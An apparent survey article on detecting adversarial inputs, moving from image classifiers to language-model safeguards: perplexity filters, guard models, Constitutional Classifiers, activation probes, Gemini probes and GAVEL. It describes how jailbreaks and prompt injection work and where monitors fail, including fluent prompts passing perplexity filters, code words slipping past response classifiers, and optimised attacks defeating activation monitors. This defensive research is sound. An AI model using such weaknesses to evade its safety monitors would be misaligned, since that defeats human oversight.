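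In Mumcu and Yilmaz's adaptive test, the detector's AUC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 as the budget, the most an attacker may change each pixel value, rose from 4 to 128 on the 0–255 scale. With a budget of 128, an attacker can make a photograph of a cat match one of a dog wherever their pixel values differ by no more than half the scale. A strong attack should do much better with that much freedom, so the nearly constant AUC suggests that this attack was too weak.

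### Where the theorem doesn't apply

The theorem applies to attackers who can choose any perturbation within the budget. It does not limit how well a detector can catch an oblivious attacker, who uses only a few of those perturbations, or an attacker who lacks the classifier's weights and can make only a few attempts. A hidden-layer detector could catch nearly all of these attacks, and that would not imply any advance in classification.

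The factor of two also means that detection could be easier than classification at the same budget. In 2021, the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without extra photographs reached about 79% robust accuracy at a budget of 4, while the same method reached only about 65% at 8. By the converse result, a detector could in principle reach about 79% robust accuracy at 8, though its clean accuracy would also be about 79%.

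The construction cannot feasibly check every possibility in its search. With whole pixel values and a search distance of 4, a CIFAR-10 image has up to $9^{3072}$ neighbours, a number with more than 2,900 digits. Tramèr considers an efficient version of the reduction implausible, at least by this method. But the classifier needs only one accepted neighbour, and a gradient search may find one. Running such a search on attacked images would be a useful test. If the model labels the accepted neighbours correctly, the defender has a promising classifier, and if it labels them wrongly, the search has found images that evade the detector.

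The proof also needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Adversarial patches, which change one small region of an image as much as the attacker likes, have no obvious distance of this kind. Suppose someone changes a 5 × 5 patch in one corner of a CIFAR-10 image, then another in the opposite corner. Each change covers 25 pixels, but the smallest square patch that covers both is the whole image, which has 1,024 pixels.

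### Detectors with a guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation within the budget can defeat it on a given image. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, trained classifiers that allow such proofs. Their method computes a region that contains every output an attacker could cause. If the whole region has the same label, no perturbation within the budget can change that label. On MNIST, they proved that no attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.1 could raise the error above 5.8%.

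The same computation can serve as a detector that flags any input whose label it can't certify. Suppose an attacker moves a correctly classified image by up to 0.1 and changes its label. The original image is within 0.1 of the altered one and has a different label, so the detector can't certify the altered image and always flags it. The detector may also flag clean images. For clean images that pass, the halfway argument extends the guarantee to attacks of up to 0.2.

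In 2021, Sheikholeslami and colleagues trained a classifier and detector together, with a guarantee for the combination. Tramèr compared their CIFAR-10 results with those of a 2020 certified classifier by Zhang, Chen and colleagues. The detector had a certified robust accuracy of 37% at a budget of 8, close to the classifier's 39% at a budget of 4. The detector had 32% at 16, and the classifier had 33% at 8. These figures are almost what the theorem predicts, and the certified detector doesn't need the slow search. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because unlimited computing time can improve certification by checking every point within the budget.

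These guarantees reduce accuracy on clean images. RobustBench lists a version of the certified classifier that labels 44.73% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 94.78% for an ordinary classifier. A later paper, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022), gives the network several output classes for detected attacks instead of one.

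## Prompt filters and activation probes in language models

A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a chemical weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make the model answer such a request anyway. In a related attack, prompt injection, the attacker puts hostile text in a web page or file that the model reads while doing a task for someone else.

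Early work on adversarial text resembled the work on images. In *Input-specific Attention Subnetworks for Adversarial Detection*, Biju, Sriram and colleagues (2022) studied BERT, a smaller language model that researchers adapt to tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. The attacks swapped, deleted or misspelled words until BERT chose the wrong label. The detector uses BERT's 144 attention heads, the units that pass information between the words of a sentence. For each input, it searches for a small set of heads, usually 20 to 40, that still produces the same label. It then reverses the selection in the middle layers and records how the predictions change. Biju and colleagues expected a successful attack to depend on an exact combination of heads. A small network trained on these records was 80–90% accurate across ten tasks and 11 kinds of attack. The method needs a separate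 search for every sentence, which would be slow in a busy service.

The framework for adversarial images fits jailbreaks less well. There may be no clean original to compare with, and researchers have no agreed measure of distance between two texts. The number of changed words is a poor measure, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and a translation can change every word while preserving the meaning. Without a distance there is no perturbation budget, so Tramèr's theorem doesn't apply.

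A jailbroken language model can interpret a harmful request correctly and fail by answering it, whereas an image classifier fails by misidentifying its input, such as taking a cat for a dog. A monitor for a language model therefore looks for harmful meaning more than for signs of tampering. It should flag even an undisguised request for a nerve agent recipe.

### Perplexity filters

The simplest filter flags improbable text. A language model gives each token $t_i$ a probability based on the tokens before it, and the perplexity of a prompt with $n$ tokens is

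$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Big).$$

A text has a perplexity of 10 if every token has a probability of 0.1, and 1,000 if every token has a probability of 0.001. Some automated attacks append a string of tokens that looks like gibberish and has a high perplexity.

This average can miss a short odd string in a long prompt. If a prompt has 80 ordinary tokens with probability 0.1 each and 20 odd ones with probability 0.001 each, its perplexity is only about 25. A filter can avoid this problem by scoring short windows of text. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested a filter with 16-token windows. In the example above, one such window would fit inside the odd string and have a perplexity of 1,000.

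The filter's threshold was set to block 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions. An attack that built its prompts from fluent sentences succeeded about as often with the filter as without it. The method's basic limit is that it blocks improbable text, and a harmful request in good English is not improbable. The filter is an input-level detector if a separate model computes the probabilities, but it is closer to an output-level detector if it uses the protected model's own probabilities, as in this test.

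### Classifiers that read the prompt or the response

A guard model is a second language model trained to label text as harmful or harmless. In the same tests, a guard model that checked both prompts and responses cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. Another attack, in which a language model kept rewriting its own prompts, succeeded 19% of the time against the guard model.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a system of this kind from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They built it in four steps:

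1. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. Explaining school chemistry is permitted, for example, and acquiring restricted chemicals is forbidden.
2. A language model without safety training generated prompts and responses on both kinds of subject.
3. Other programs translated and paraphrased these examples or rewrote them as jailbreaks, to make the training data more varied.
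4. They trained one classifier on the prompts and another on the responses.

After each token the model writes, the response classifier estimates how likely the complete response is to be harmful, and the system stops the response if the estimate passes a threshold. This can block a harmful answer to a prompt that looked harmless, though the user may already have read the beginning.

Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak in a prototype, with payments of up to $15,000. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody had obtained answers to all ten test questions that were even half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. A later version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared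 with 14% for the model alone. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that one participant in a bug bounty did find a universal jailbreak.

Checking the prompt and the response separately can miss harmful exchanges. If a prompt sets up code words, a classifier that sees only the response can mistake it for harmless talk about food flavourings. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, addressed this with an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with its prompt. It used 50% more compute than the two separate classifiers.

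### Activation probes

The protected model already processes the same text, and a probe makes use of that work. For each token $t$, it takes the activations $h_t$ from one or more layers, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum $z_t$ into a probability $p_t$ that the text is harmful:

$$z_t = w \cdot h_t + b, \qquad p_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}.$$

If two activations are 2 and −1, their weights $w$ are 1.5 and 0.5, and the constant $b$ is −1, the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the probability is 82%. To train a probe, developers run the model on harmful and harmless examples and adjust $w$ and $b$ without changing the model.

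A probe takes little compute because it needs only one multiplication and one addition per activation. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters takes about eight billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

The scores of the individual tokens still have to become one score for the whole text. The obvious choice is the average, but it fails on long prompts for the same reason as the perplexity of a whole prompt. If ten tokens in a prompt of 10,000 score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.001. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, instead keep a moving average that favours recent tokens,

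$$m_t = 0.5\,p_t + 0.5\,m_{t-1},$$

and use its highest value. In the example, it reaches 0.999 after the tenth harmful token.

Training has a similar difficulty, because the labels apply to whole exchanges. Two conversations may begin with the same harmless chemistry question, and only one may go on to something dangerous. An ordinary training method would push the probe towards 50% on the shared beginning. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues average the sums over 16 tokens to get $\bar z_t$, then weight each token's share of the loss by

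$$a_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}}.$$

A token with an averaged sum of 3 gets about 400 times the weight of one with −3. The probe is therefore penalized almost nothing for rating the beginning of a harmful conversation as harmless, but heavily for a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless one. Both changes improved the probe, as did reading more layers. The best version read all the layers and missed about 1.4% of the attacks in a fixed collection.

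### Probes compared with text classifiers

Probes generally perform as well as text classifiers that need much more compute, but not as well as the best classifiers. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes and separate classifiers of several sizes on the same 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. On new attacks, the moving-average probe ranked between two classifiers that used about 2% and 9% as much compute as the protected model. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest classifier, which used 0.6%. Retraining a copy of the model's last layer worked about as well as a separate classifier that used 25%. Some of the test prompts came from people who had attacked other classifiers, so this comparison tests the equivalent of an oblivious attacker.

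In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested probes on the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B. The probes looked for conversations with serious real-world consequences, such as medical ones, so the test measured how well they detected meaning rather than attacks. Their AUC was similar to that of language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and they used around a millionth of the compute. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the cases, compared with 55% for the best language model.

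*Safety Beyond the Interface*, from September 2026, applies a neural network with 12.6 million parameters to the activations of an eight-billion-parameter model. It reports an F1 score of 82.7 on BeaverTails, a public dataset. F1 combines the share of harmful examples caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Three seven-billion-parameter guard models had scored between 84.4 and 89.9 on BeaverTails in other papers, so the network comes fairly close for its size.

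A probe might detect little more than alarming words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tests this on XSTest, whose safe and unsafe prompts both contain such words. Probes had AUCs from 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best classifier based on words alone. On prompts by other authors, the probes' AUCs fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, and the word classifier's fell to 0.640. The probes evidently use more than vocabulary, but much of their lead over the word classifier depended on the test set.

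As with images, the activations contain no information that isn't already in the input. The probe's advantage is that it can use a very capable model's interpretation of the text, which the operator already computes by running the model.

### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They compared them with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protected model, which they also prompted to act as a classifier. The long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code. None of the three probes below had trained on long prompts. The last of them, the window probe, computes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest one. All figures are percentages:

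| Error | Averaging probe | Moving-average probe | Window probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed short attacks | 13.7 | 11.4 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Missed attacks in long prompts | 99.1 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 63.3 | 5.4 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Missed known jailbreaks | 70.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Missed attacks disguised as stories | 47.6 | 14.2 | 42.5 | 20.7 |
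| Flagged ordinary short prompts | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Flagged ordinary long prompts | 0.5 | 13.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Flagged harmless security questions | 11.4 | 16.8 | 6.7 | 14.1 |

The averaging probe missed almost every attack in a long prompt. Using the highest value instead solves that problem, but it makes false alarms more likely as the text gets longer. If each token had a one-in-a-million chance of a high score by accident, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would set off the alarm 59% of the time. This is probably why the moving-average probe flagged 13.6% of ordinary long prompts. It also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

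The window probe had about half as many false alarms as Flash on harmless security questions, but missed about twice as many of the attacks disguised as stories or spread over several turns. In a combined score that counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, Flash had an error of 2.04% and the window probe 2.64%. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Training another type of probe directly on long prompts brought the error down to 2.38% but made training 22 times as expensive.

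### Why developers combine them

A cheap detector with too many false alarms can still be useful if a better one checks its alarms. The average cost per harmless prompt is then

$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2,$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the costs of the two detectors and $f$ is the share of prompts that the first one passes on. If the probe costs 0.1% as much as the protected model, the text classifier 25%, and the probe passes on 5% of prompts, the total is 0.1 + 0.05 × 25 = 1.35%. The probe's threshold can be low, because a false alarm at this stage costs some computing time and doesn't block a user. An attack that the probe misses, however, never reaches the second detector.

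The two kinds of detector also make different mistakes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested detectors on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break Anthropic's systems, and found that a probe and a text classifier agreed less closely than two text classifiers did. The probe nearly matched the larger text classifier, though it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Averaging the probe's score with the text classifier's let through fewer attacks than either detector alone, and fewer than a pair of text classifiers. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding even a text classifier weaker than the probe improved the result.

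In Google's version, the probe classifies a prompt when the score is clearly high or low and sends uncertain cases to Flash. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than using either detector alone, although the margins of error were wide. Google has since put probes into the public versions of Gemini.

In Anthropic's version, a probe on all exchanges with Claude Sonnet 4.5 passes on about 5.5% of them. A text classifier then reads each of these, and the system decides by the weighted sum

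$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

The table compares this system with its predecessors. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer:

| System | Added computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
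|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The new system clearly saves computation. Anthropic puts its overhead at roughly 1% of the model's own computation. The evidence on security is weaker because testers found so few serious vulnerabilities. At the first system's rate, the 198,000 attempts on the new one would have produced 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours. However, the payments, some of the questions and the protected model had all changed since the first test.

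Anthropic also presents the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% of 2025. In the table, though, the older design refuses only 0.073% of requests, and the two systems that use exchange classifiers without a probe refuse less than the newest one. The probe greatly reduced the computation the system needs and added few refusals, but it didn't lower the refusal rate. Still, 0.05% means 500 refusals per million requests, while the false positive rates of 1% to 5% common in the image experiments would mean 10,000 to 50,000.

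Anthropic argues that a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its output. But Alotaibi and Ahmed report that optimised attacks have defeated activation monitors in language models. Such attacks also defeated hidden-layer detectors for images.

### Shortcuts and unfamiliar attacks

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may not be the attack. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) found that the usual test for injection probes can be passed without using the model. Position in the conversation and text length alone gave an AUC between 0.91 and 0.98. The late principal components of MNIST images had misled researchers in much the same way, because they depended on whether the border was black.

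Kale and Vishwanath found that standard probes flagged 92–98% of harmless text formatted like an injection. Adding such text to the training data cut this to 3–16% across six models. False alarms on conversations without an injection fell from 41–80% to 4–27%. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the retrained probes caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the model, compared with 91% before. False alarms also stayed low in applications missing from the training data, but detection there varied by model. The same data improved a filter that reads only the text, so part of the apparent difference between probes and text classifiers may come from their training examples.

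David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tried to make probes work better on unfamiliar attacks. They add a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify that message, and apply the probe at the end of the instruction. The system then discards the instruction, so it doesn't change the answer the user receives. They trained the probe on 12 of 13 datasets, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

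Asking for the labels "malicious" or "benign" raised the average AUC by 3.8 percentage points on a Llama model, 3.2 on Gemma and 0.6 on Qwen, which had little room to improve. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" or "B" worked about as well on Llama and Gemma. The request to classify therefore seems to matter more than the categories it names, although naming the real categories helped at a false positive rate of 1%.

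Thresholds are as hard to transfer for language models as for image detectors. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in another dataset.

### Rules over activations

A probe's score doesn't explain why the probe flagged a conversation. In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) divide the decision to flag a conversation into parts that a person can read and edit. They define 23 "cognitive elements", such as making a threat, building trust or discussing tax. For each element, they tell a language model to think about it while revising a few hundred short texts, and they record the model's activations. They then train a small neural network on these recordings to recognise the elements, and use it to check every new conversation for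 them.

The operator combines the elements into rules. The rule for phishing, or tricking people into giving away information, is

$$\text{create content} \wedge (\text{click} \vee \text{provide} \vee \text{personal information}),$$

where "click" and "provide" mean telling the reader to do so. If the model discusses personal information without writing content for someone, the rule doesn't apply. An operator can change a rule without retraining the network, and can look up which tokens triggered it.

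Rozenfeld and colleagues tested GAVEL on Mistral-7B with nine kinds of misuse, including romance scams and racist content. Its average AUC was 0.99, compared with 0.87 for Meta's Llama Guard 4 and 0.69 for OpenAI's moderation tool, but those tools were not made for some of these categories. An ordinary classifier trained on the same model's activations, one misuse category at a time, is a better comparison. It had an AUC of 0.97, so most of GAVEL's lead over the moderation tools doesn't depend on GAVEL's rules. The rules did reduce false alarms on harmless conversations about related subjects, from an average of 7% to almost none.

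When told what to look for, GPT-4 detected undisguised misuse as well as GAVEL did. When harmless chatter surrounded the harmful content, GPT-4's detection rate fell to 12% for conversations that encouraged delusions and 15% for election propaganda, while GAVEL's stayed above 85% in every category. Language models wrote both the test conversations and GAVEL's training texts, which may have made detection easier for GAVEL.

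GAVEL raised false alarms on 8.8% of everyday conversations from one public collection and 0.8% from another. Even the lower figure is 16 times the refusal rate of Anthropic's system. In July 2026, when GAVEL was on the programme of the Black Hat security conference, SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) still described it as a research project.
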